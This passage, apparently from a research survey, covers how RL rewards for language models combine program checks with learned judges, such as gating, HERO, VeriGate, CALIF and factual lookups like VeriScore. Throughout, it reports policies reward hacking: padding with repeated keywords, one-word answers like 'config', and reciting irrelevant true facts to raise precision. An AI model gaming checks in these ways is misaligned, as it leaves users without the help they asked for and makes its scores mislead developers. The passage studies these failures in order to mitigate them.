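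In that task the learned score protected a weak check, whereas a gate usually uses the check to protect the score. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes how some developers add a preference model to the checks in instruction following, with a similar aim. Damani and colleagues' discriminator could protect the check because it kept learning as the policy changed. A fixed judge might not recognise a new way of exploiting the check.

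Other comparisons also favour multiplying. In *Trust Your Memory* (2026), a study of smart-home assistants, accuracy fell by 4.62% when a sum replaced a product in which any single failure could cancel the reward. However, a good result from a product does not show that both factors helped. *CriticHack* (2026) tested robot policies whose reward multiplied a reward model's score by the probability of success estimated by a verifier, a second model trained on labelled outcomes. On a drawer task, the product led to 56 and 52 successes out of 64 in two training runs, while the verifier alone led to 55 and 53. The reward model added no measurable benefit, probably because the verifier already covered what mattered.

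For the tenant's letter, the verifier covers only a small part of quality, and the judge has to assess the rest. In the maths experiment, the policy could earn an easy reward (for staying short) only by meeting a hard requirement (the correct answer), so it had to keep working on the hard part. In open-ended tasks, the check is often the easy part, and once the policy has learned to pass it, the check no longer restricts access to the judge's reward.

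### When every answer passes

Suppose the policy has learned to cite only real laws, so that $c = 1$ for every letter in the group. With a weighted sum, the advantage becomes

$$A_i = \frac{(J_i + w) - (\text{mean}(J) + w)}{\text{std}(J)} = \frac{J_i - \text{mean}(J)}{\text{std}(J)}$$

The judge alone then steers training, under a gate as well, because multiplying every score by 1 changes nothing.

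If the citations in the example's two failing letters were corrected and their scores from the judge stayed the same, all four advantages would match the "judge alone" column. The advantage of the honest letter that had passed from the start would fall from +0.47 under the gate to −0.77, even though its text had not changed.

The check starts to lose influence well before the policy is perfect. If each of $G$ answers passes independently with probability $p$, the chance that they all get the same result is

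$$p^G + (1 - p)^G$$

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses this expression for the share of groups in which a pass-or-fail reward gives the policy no learning signal. With sixteen answers per group, that share is 44% at a pass rate of 95% and 85% at a pass rate of 99%. In the remaining groups, an answer that fails while the others pass usually gets a large negative advantage, which keeps the policy from losing the skill but gives it no guidance on anything else.

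Changing how the algorithm normalises rewards does not help when every answer passes a check. Liu, Dong and colleagues point out that GRPO discards information when it normalises a sum of rewards. In a group of two answers, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. Their variant preserves the difference by normalising each reward within the group before adding them. It raised the tool-calling accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.2% to 32.8%. But a check that every answer passes has no variation to normalise, so it still contributes zero. A developer can postpone this by adding harder checks, at least until the policy learns to pass those too.

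The designs differ more when every answer in a group fails the check. If the two scores are added, the judge's score alone again determines which answers are favored. If the check gates the judge's score, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This avoids rewarding exploits but wastes the hardest prompts.

### Ranking answers within the pass and fail groups

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, designed a method called HERO to make use of such prompts without letting failing answers overtake passing ones. It first separates the answers to a prompt by the result of the check. Within each set, it rescales the judge's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

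$$u = \frac{J - \min J}{\max J - \min J}$$

The reward is then

$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the answer fails the check} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, failing answers receive rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 and passing answers between 0.9 and 1.1, so the failing exploit ranks below the honest pass whatever score the judge gives it. Unlike a gate, HERO still ranks the failing letters, but in the example it puts them in the wrong order because the judge scores the exploit higher. The passing exploit still has the highest reward.

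HERO ranks failing answers because some of them deserve credit. Meta developed it on maths problems, where a program compares the final answer with a key and often rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. On 750 answers to problems that are difficult to check, the program accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model for maths, at its most lenient setting, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. The reward model can therefore often pick out correct answers that the program rejects.

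The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. They tested it on four similar sets of problems and on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. For HardVerify-Math, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with the answer key.

| Reward | Easy to check, average | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
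| Check alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Sum, best of three weights | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO without prompt weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The sum did barely better than the check alone, even at its best weight. HERO also gives more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores vary widely, but its rescaling beat the sum even without this weighting. HERO's advantage depended on the training data. When Tao and colleagues trained on problems that the program could not check reliably, HERO scored 59.0 on HardVerify-Math and the reward model alone scored 59.2.

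The narrow ranges limit the judge's influence only in groups with both passes and failures, where the distance between the two ranges dominates. If every answer fails, all the rewards lie between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is proportional to $\alpha$. The $\alpha$ cancels, so the judge has its full influence on that group. The same happens with $\beta$ when every answer passes.

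This matters because the reward model was easy to exploit on its own. When Tao and colleagues trained a policy against it on problems that the program could not check, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of maths problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then almost to zero. HERO's good performance suggests that groups with mixed results kept the policy from drifting this far, but such groups would become rare in an open-ended task with an easy check.

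### Using the learned score only when the check gives no signal

VeriGate, from the University of Maryland, also uses a learned score, but only on the hardest prompts, where every answer in the group fails the check. The score comes from a process reward model, a judge that scores each step of a solution. If some answers pass and others fail, the policy learns from the check alone. If all of them pass, it learns nothing from the group. Despite the method's name, this rule is different from the gate described above.

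Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, so a step gets more credit if it leads to a good continuation. The algorithm then normalises these sums across the group, so the policy gains nothing from a trick that adds the same amount to every step's credit on a prompt or multiplies it all by the same factor. The policy can still gain from a trick that raises the scores of some answers more than others, which is the usual form of reward hacking.

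Agrawal and colleagues tested how much the restriction matters by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without it. They also tried a simpler method, which multiplies the step scores into one reward for the whole answer. The table gives accuracy on three sets of maths problems:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Step scores multiplied, on every prompt | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
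| Step scores multiplied, only if all answers fail | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate's step credit, on every prompt | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

The restriction prevented a lot of damage but did less to improve on the check alone. The reported gain of about 20% for this model is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from AMC, where accuracy started low. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was at most about two points on four of the six test sets and between three and four points on the other two.

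In a further ablation, the researchers mixed the two signals on every prompt by adding $\lambda$ times the result of the check to each step's score, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Raising $\lambda$ did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, particularly on GSM8K and AMC. This agrees with HERO's poor results for a fixed-weight sum. However, adding the check's result to every step is an unusual way to mix the signals. If the algorithm then sums the scores of later steps, as VeriGate does, a correct solution with more steps receives the bonus more times. A single bonus per answer might have done better.

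Although the learned score was only a fallback, it also had a large role. Before training, all sampled answers failed on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, the main training set, and after one pass through the data with ordinary GRPO they still failed on 39.9%. To see what the policy learned from such prompts, Agrawal and colleagues had a second process reward model score the answers. The policy trained on multiplied step scores averaged 0.51 with the model used in training but only 0.03 with the second model. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 with the training model and 0.14 with the second. This is good evidence that VeriGate led to less exploitation of the training model. But both policies solved fewer than 2% of the problems, so the steps that the second model scored higher did not lead to more correct answers.

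### Sending each criterion to a program or a judge

All these designs leave the judge to score the whole answer, including properties that a program could check. A judge may give a persuasive letter credit for an invented law, and the check then has to offset the error. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* avoids this by tagging each criterion in a rubric for scoring by either a program or a judge. Its developers at Huawei used this method to train a model to answer questions about images.

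For a criterion with the program tag, a language model first extracts the relevant value from the answer, such as a time or a position in the image. A program compares this value with a stored target. The model is not given the target, because it might copy the target instead of reading the answer. It is not given the image either, because it might solve the task itself and fill in what the answer left out. The developers also forbid the model from extracting a verdict such as "the answer correctly describes the man's position", because the program could only compare it with "true", and the result would still depend on a judge's opinion.

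For the other criteria, a judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1. With $s_k$ for the score of criterion $k$, after some rescaling within the group, and $w_k$ for its weight, the reward is

$$r = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Both factors in front of the sum are gates that can set the whole score to 0. $m_{\text{format}}$ is 0 if the answer repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages. $m_{\text{content}}$ is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met, so extra detail can't make up for these failures.

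In the tenant example, suppose the citation carries a quarter of the rubric's weight and the judge had given both the honest pass and the failing exploit full credit for it. If a program scores the citation instead, the failing exploit's score falls from 1.0 to 0.75, still above the honest pass's 0.6. If the rubric also marks the citation as essential, the failing exploit's score drops to zero. The passing exploit keeps its 1.0 in either case.

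The developers compared this reward with one based only on the final answer, using three sets of training data. With this reward, the average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The two rewards differed in several ways, so the gains can't be attributed to the program alone.

In a separate audit, the developers wrote 1,000 bad answers of four kinds and measured how often the scoring model gave undeserved credit, with and without the program. On ordinary answers, the two versions were about equally accurate (95.0% and 95.3%).

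| Bad answers | With program | Without program |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to deceive the model | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The program slightly reduced errors of every kind. On the answers written to deceive, the false-positive rate was higher for criteria that went to the program (21.4%) than for those that went to the judge (13.7%). The two sets of criteria differ, so this does not mean that judging is safer. It does show that a policy can still deceive the language model that extracts the value, even if the comparison afterwards is exact.

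### RewardAgent and the evidence from fixed answers

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents RewardAgent, a system for general questions that decides which checks to run for each prompt. A language model called the router reads the instruction and chooses whether to use an agent that checks facts, an agent that checks explicit constraints, both, or neither. The reward is a weighted sum of the agents' scores and the score of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, with every weight set to 1.

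The factuality agent saves effort by checking only the claims on which two answers differ. It writes search queries about those differences, collects evidence from either Google or the language model's stored knowledge, and scores both answers against it. The constraint agent picks out requirements such as a maximum length or a required keyword, then writes and runs a short Python program to test each one. If a program crashes, the agent gets the error message and tries again. The score is the share of constraints that the answer meets.

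Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Two existing benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, covered factual errors, and a new set of 444 pairs covered constraints. ArmoRM alone scored 56.5% overall, while the best version of RewardAgent, which used GPT-4o mini for its agents, scored 72.5%.

To find out where the gain came from, they replaced each agent with a single request for a score from the same language model:

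| Version | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Without factuality agent | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Without constraint agent | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Without either | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Right agent chosen by hand | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |

Each agent helped mainly on the task it was built for, and the last row shows that the router made some mistakes that lowered the score. Live search reduced the overall score from 72.5% to 70.3%, possibly because the results contained irrelevant material. The best version therefore took its facts from GPT-4o mini itself instead of from search. Only its constraint programs were checks by the definition used here. The factuality agent was a judge with a more careful procedure, and a policy could learn to exploit its factual errors.

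*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports smaller gains from code checks on another benchmark of fixed answers, RewardBench v2. Adding these checks to a judge's overall score raised the result from 80.0 to 80.7. All the gain came from one of six categories, which rose from 61.8 to 66.4. Adding the checks to a combination of rubric and overall scores raised the result from 84.7 to 85.1.

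Benchmarks of this kind do not test whether a reward withstands sustained optimisation, because their answers were written before the reward was computed and no policy could search for the reward's weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* says that a scoring error only adds noise when the set of answers is fixed, but that a systematic error during online training gives the policy an incentive to exploit it.

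Peng and colleagues also used RewardAgent to select the best of 32 answers, and it chose better ones than ArmoRM did on factual questions and on instructions with constraints. This puts some optimization pressure on the reward, but not much, because picking the best of $n$ answers moves the output from the original policy by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 2.5 for 32 answers. The policy is also never updated, so it can't learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

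The training experiment was offline. RewardAgent scored eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter model was then trained to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose from 54.8% to 55.3%, whereas training on ArmoRM's choices reduced it to 51.6%. The checks produced better training data. But the answers the model wrote during training were never scored, so training could not reward it for a new exploit.

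HERO, VeriGate and the Huawei system did face a policy that kept adapting, but their developers tested them mainly on questions with known answers, where a check covers most of what matters. The task given to the agents that had to produce valid files is closer to the tenant's letter, since a rubric judge scored their work and the check covered only the file format. But the comparison with and without that check reports the training reward and the randomness of the policy's output, and neither would show whether the agents had learned to exploit the judge in files that opened correctly.

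## Checks on length, format and wording

People often attach constraints to a request, such as a word limit, a number of paragraphs or a phrase to avoid. A program can test these without analyzing the answer's meaning, so they are the easiest partial checks to build for an open-ended task, but a useless answer can often pass them.

### From a word limit to a reward

If the tenant wants a letter of at most 300 words, the check takes two lines of Python:

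```python
def within_limit(answer, limit=300):
    return len(answer.split()) <= limit
```

The function splits the letter at its spaces, counts the pieces and returns true or false, which training converts to 1 or 0. An empty letter passes, and so does a letter that repeats the word "tenant" 300 times.

Developers write one such function for each type of constraint and fill in the number or keyword for each prompt. IFEval, the most popular benchmark for this skill, has 25 types. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found that most models had overfitted to those 25, and wrote 58 new types for a harder benchmark, IFBench, and another 29 for training. An IFBench constraint might require two statements for every question, or words that alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables. The benchmark has 300 prompts, mostly requests that users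 had sent to ChatGPT. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 256 of them have one constraint and 44 have two.

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues took instructions from a public dataset and appended up to six constraints to each, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. With $v_i$ equal to 1 if the answer satisfies constraint $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_i$ for the points that constraint is worth, the reward is

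$$V = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

An answer can therefore earn part of the reward by satisfying some of the constraints. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training language models, gives a reward only if the answer satisfies all of them.

An LLM judge could also count words, but language models are bad at it. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi et al., 2025) compared programs with a judge on the pairs of answers that the same group had built to test RewardAgent on constraints. When the worse answer broke a constraint on length, format or keywords, programs picked the better one in 60.6% of pairs, and the judge, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, in 31.5%. When it broke a constraint on style or content, programs were right in 13.2% of pairs and QwQ-32B in 48.1%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the scores below 50% probably mean that ties counted as errors.

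Programs can also be wrong, especially now that language models often write them. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the model rewrite its programs whenever fewer than 95% of a sample were correct. In the final set, which covered about 1,000 constraints, 96.3% of the programs were correct. A policy can learn to exploit a faulty program just as it exploits a biased judge.

Even correct programs measure little of what makes an answer good. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* counted the checkable constraints in about 5,000 prompts from a dataset built for this kind of training. The prompts averaged 1.78 constraints each, and about two-thirds of the constraints specified words the answer had to contain, avoid, or put in a certain place.

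### Passing the checks without doing the task

Pyatkin and colleagues used these checks as the only reward for Tülu 3 8B, an open model from their institute, the Allen Institute for AI. They started from a version already trained with DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The model's score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. Because the training constraints did not include IFBench's, the model must have learned something more general than a fixed set of tricks. It improved most on constraints about individual words, from 7.0 to 48.1.

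The model's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes this benchmark as a set of prompts reflecting real use, on which a model's answers are compared with GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for the unfair advantage of longer answers. Scores on tests of maths, knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 2.3 points, so the damage was mainly to open-ended answers.

In an extreme case, the prompt described a flower shop and asked how far it should cut the price of a pot to maximise its daily profit. The answer also had to have at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords, and highlight at least six sections. The policy repeated the keywords in bold and never attempted the calculation. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of their constraints are contrived, and few users would want "interview" in the answer to a pricing problem,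 but a user who did would still want the problem solved.

The reward explains this behaviour. Under a word limit or a ban on certain words, each extra sentence is another chance to lose reward, and a helpful sentence earns nothing. When there is a minimum length, repetition is the easiest way to comply. A milder form of the same pressure can be useful, for example when a user asks for only a date and doesn't want an introduction to it. In *SciIF* (2026), a model trained with program checks on scientific instructions also improved by 2.8 points on IFEval, with the gains concentrated in constraints that penalise extra "helpful" text.

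### A judge that restrains the check

To repair the damage, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on human preferences. With $S$ for its score and $\tau$ for a threshold, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \tau \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \tau \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

They set $\tau$ to 7, roughly the reward model's average score. As in a gate, the reward model's score counts only if the answer passes a check, but here it matters only which side of 7 the score falls on. Raising the score from 8 to 12 doesn't increase the reward, so once answers clear the threshold, training does little to push the policy toward exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

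If a prompt has several constraints, satisfying one is enough to make $V$ positive. Suppose there are two, worth half a point each. A good answer that satisfies one earns 1.5, while a poor answer that satisfies both earns 0.5. A poor answer that satisfies only one earns 0, the same as an answer that satisfies neither. The judge matters more than the checks at these weights, but the checks would matter more at ten points per constraint.

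After 1,100 training steps, the policy scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. It recovered more than four-fifths of the AlpacaEval 2 loss caused by training on the checks alone, but kept less than half of that training's gain on IFEval and about a quarter of its gain on IFBench. The comparison is imperfectly controlled because the new run sampled eight answers per prompt and the standard set-up sampled sixteen. AlpacaEval 2 also relies on a judge, which may share some of the reward model's preferences.

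Here the policy exploited the checks, and the reward model, acting as a judge, limited the damage. Developers usually hope for the reverse, that checks will limit what a policy can gain by exploiting a judge. The reward model didn't need to be very good for this, because a page of repeated keywords is easy to recognise as a bad answer. A judge that is easy to fool with flattery or padding can still detect that a response contains no answer.

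### Empty answers from leading models

Much larger models show a similar pattern. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave leading models the requests from IFBench with and without the added constraints. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each answer dealt with the request, from 1 to 10. All the models scored well without the constraints. Their scores fell when the constraints were added, and fell most for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

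DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, earned a rating of 9.33 for an explanation when the prompt had no constraint. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This answer got full credit on the check but a rating of 2.00 from the judges.

Some loss is expected because the judges rated each answer against the request alone, without the added constraint. An answer with every word on a new line looks strange when the judge hasn't been shown that instruction, and some of IFBench's constraints would make almost any text worse. But neither reason can explain the loss from requiring five numbers, because a normal explanation can easily contain that many.

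Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of the Allen Institute's published OLMo 3 models, from before and after training with verifiable rewards. In every pair, the later model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The training also covered other tasks, so the constraint checks may not be the only cause. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the reward for IFEval constraints rose together with the scores of two verifiers of general quality during training of its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both findings can be true, because the quality verifiers may have scored mainly ordinary requests and so missed a loss that appears when a request comes with a constraint.

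To isolate the effect of the checks, Yoon and colleagues trained five policies on them alone. They used two small Qwen3 models, each with and without written reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but answer quality, rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. One policy had to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, and answered only "config". Another prompt asked for definitions of four kinds of music in a list with unusual bullet marks, and the answer only named them.

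Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where a policy failed the check before training and passed it afterward. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the policy passed both before and after training. The policies had learned to leave things out generally, even where doing so brought no benefit.

### A likelihood band

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and an answer $y$,

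$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is high if the answer satisfies the constraints, and the second is high if the answer is a likely response to the request. The checks approximate the first factor, but the reward includes no estimate of the second. The CALIF method estimates the second factor with a frozen copy of the original model, which training already keeps for the KL penalty. For each answer, the copy computes $\ell$, the average log-probability per token given the request without its constraints. The answer "config" gets a very low $\ell$ because the original model would hardly ever give that response.

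CALIF uses $\ell$ to define a band for each prompt. Before training, the original model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The frozen copy scores both answers against the request alone. The first score, $\ell_0$, is the bottom of the band: a new answer should fit the request at least as well as the original model's attempt did under the same constraints. The second score, $\ell_1$, is the top. During training, the reward for an answer with likelihood score $\ell$ is

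$$r = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ V + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } V > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

An answer inside the band that fails every check also gets 0. If $\ell_0$ is higher than $\ell_1$, no answer can earn the bonus, and CALIF keeps the ordinary reward up to $\ell_1$ and gives 0 above it.

Suppose the band runs from −1.5 to −1.0, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $V$ is 1 for passing every check. A passing answer at −5 earns 1, one at −1.2 earns 1.1, and one at −0.6 earns nothing. If every answer in a group passes and only some earn the bonus, GRPO's normalisation gives the 0.1 difference as much effect as a difference of 1. This may be why CALIF preserved quality in the tests at every $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1.

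The top of the band is there because very likely text is often bad text. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model expects it again, so a policy can raise its average likelihood by repeating itself. Yoon and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the band with a bonus of $\alpha e^{\ell}$ for passing answers, which never exceeds $\alpha$ but keeps growing as an answer becomes more likely. They also tried the band with each limit removed. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

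| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks and likelihood bonus without a band | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Band without lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| Band without upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

The likelihood bonus without a band produced even worse answers than the checks alone, and they were eleven times as long. Without a lower limit, the policy again produced answers like "config".

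Across all five policies, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64 and left quality at 4.59, slightly above its starting level. The gain in constraint satisfaction was about 43% of the gain from training on the checks alone. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. On Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to bring quality back to 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at 23.00, less than a point above its starting level. On three other benchmarks, which use rubrics and include constraints on meaning, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checks alone did so in 14.

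The quality ratings all came from language models. GPT-5.6 Sol took no part in training, so the policies could not learn its weaknesses directly, but its instructions were to reward depth, which probably favoured longer answers. This may explain some of the difference between 2.96 and 4.59. Likelihood also has little to do with truth, so a fluent letter to the tenant that cites an invented law could fall well inside the band.

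Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the band with a judge, giving the same bonus to passing answers that the judge scored above its average. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge led to slightly better ratings than training with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23 for Tülu 3, and 5.32 against 4.95 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B), but to lower constraint satisfaction for both models. The training judge and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same instructions, which gave the policies trained with the judge an advantage in the ratings.

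### Programs for counting, a judge for the rest

Constraints on tone or content still need a judge. Peng and colleagues' method, VerIF, uses programs to check *hard* constraints on length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B to judge *soft* constraints such as style. The programs give a score of 1 if the answer satisfies every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B scores the soft constraints in the same way, and the reward is the average of the two scores. About 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft.

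The group trained Tülu 3 with several variants of this reward, starting from a version that had not yet been through DPO. Besides IFEval, they tested it on Multi-IF, which extends over several turns of conversation, and CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraints:

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
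| QwQ-32B for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft, hard ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Programs for hard, soft ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Programs for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Using programs instead of QwQ-32B to check the hard constraints raised the IFEval score by 2.8 points. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that does not reason first, lowered it by 7.6 points. The choice of judge mattered more than the use of programs, even though programs can check every constraint in IFEval. The training reward also grew more when QwQ-32B scored everything, and Peng and colleagues suggest this may be because a judge is easier to exploit than a program.

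With VerIF, the score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.9 to 22.0, while the policy trained by Pyatkin and colleagues started from a later and better version of Tülu 3 and fell to 21.3. The two groups' scores are not exactly comparable, since they measured the finished Tülu 3 at 39.9 and 34.5, but both policies ended far below that finished model. The rise under VerIF shows that a model that writes poorly can improve while learning to satisfy constraints, but it is not evidence that the reward would preserve the quality of a model that already writes well.

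Hong and colleagues train on the two kinds of constraint in separate stages. The policy first learns the soft constraints from pairs of better and worse answers, then trains on program checks for the hard ones. Tülu 3, again from before DPO, improved from 22.1 to 50.3 on IFBench. Its score on MT-Bench, a judged test of conversation, rose from 6.3 to 7.1. They conclude that the program checks did not reduce quality. However, the scores were measured only before the first stage and after the second, so a gain in the first could hide a loss in the second.

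A judge can also answer the much simpler question of whether the answer does what the user wanted. In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a request for a blog title in double angle brackets. A policy can pass the format check by writing the word "title" between the brackets. Their *intent check* has a language model work out what the user wants and decide whether the answer provides it. The reward is 1 if the answer passes this and the other tests, and 0 otherwise. As with the threshold that Pyatkin and colleagues used, the policy gains nothing by impressing the judge further.

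Guo and colleagues tested the intent check on held-out trap prompts designed to elicit known shortcuts. The policy took a shortcut on 14.53% of these prompts without the check and 7.60% with it. When program checks were the only reward, the share peaked at 65.74%, and a KL penalty did not prevent this. A judge with 7 billion parameters worked almost as well as one with 32 billion. A policy trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any of the four models trained with the full method, so a developer who looked only at IFEval would have chosen the wrong model.

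*Rufus-Air* combines programs and a judge in a larger training run. Its developers used 14,000 prompts with constraints that programs could check and 13,000 conversations in which a judge checked requirements that programs could not, such as whether a menu respected an allergy mentioned several turns earlier. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 77.8% on IFBench and from 45.5% to 62.9% on AdvancedIF, which has rubrics written by experts. Responses shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600. In the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, shorter answers were a sign of missing content. The rise on AdvancedIF makes missing content less likely here, but the developers did not rate the quality of the constrained answers separately.

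They also tried adding optional criteria for content that the user would welcome but had not required. With about ten criteria per prompt, the policy began to write long, repetitive answers to satisfy as many as possible. They went back to scoring only what an answer must do.

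## Factual lookups in long answers

An answer can satisfy every constraint on length and wording and still be false. To check its facts, a system has to identify its claims and compare them with documents the policy did not write. Language models do most of the identifying and comparing, so the result still depends partly on how a model interprets the text.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose the tenant's letter contains the sentence "Your landlord must give two months' notice and can't evict you without a court order." A lookup first splits this into two claims, which can be true or false separately. It then searches for each claim, collects passages, and labels the claim as supported or not. If the whole letter makes $T$ claims and the passages support $S$ of them, its *precision* is

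$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

so a letter with 16 supported claims out of 20 scores 80%.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used versions of this lookup. FActScore (2023) splits biographies into "atomic facts", each with a single piece of information. VeriScore (2024) also works on other subjects. It extracts only verifiable claims and compares each with ten web search results. Because nobody has a list of all the facts a good answer should contain, VeriScore estimates recall as $\min(1, S/K)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims in the answer and $K$ is the median number of claims in answers to similar questions.

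Only the search and the arithmetic happen without a language model. One model call extracts the claims, and another decides whether the passages support each one. Both calls can make mistakes. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. It also counted two supported claims where the answer had made nearly the same statement twice, that a woman was a community leader.

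Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's labels. On claims where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. So the lookup rarely accepted a claim it should have rejected, whereas GPT-4o-mini's errors in the rubric experiments mostly gave too much credit. Under a check like VeriScore, a policy can gain little from false claims but a lot from true claims that the user didn't ask for.

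### The immigration lawyer

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in early experiments with factual rewards at Meta. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the policy replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail but told the user almost nothing about Wildes. In the extreme case, a policy could recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

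Precision alone also permits the opposite trick, because an answer with one correct fact scores 100%. The reward that the researchers settled on, first published in August 2025, therefore has three terms:

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J$$

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, $J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one that the original model wrote for the same question, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

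Because of the added 1, the first term already gives longer answers a higher score when precision is equal. An answer with a single correct claim scores 1/2, while one with fifty correct claims scores 50/51.

The policy was Llama 3.1 8B, which learned to reason before answering from about 3,000 examples and then trained on about 4,000 questions with a variant of GRPO. The original Llama 3.1 8B also acted as the judge. The researchers tested the results on six sets of questions, using VeriScore for the facts and GPT-4o to compare each answer with the original model's. They varied the two weights:

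| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
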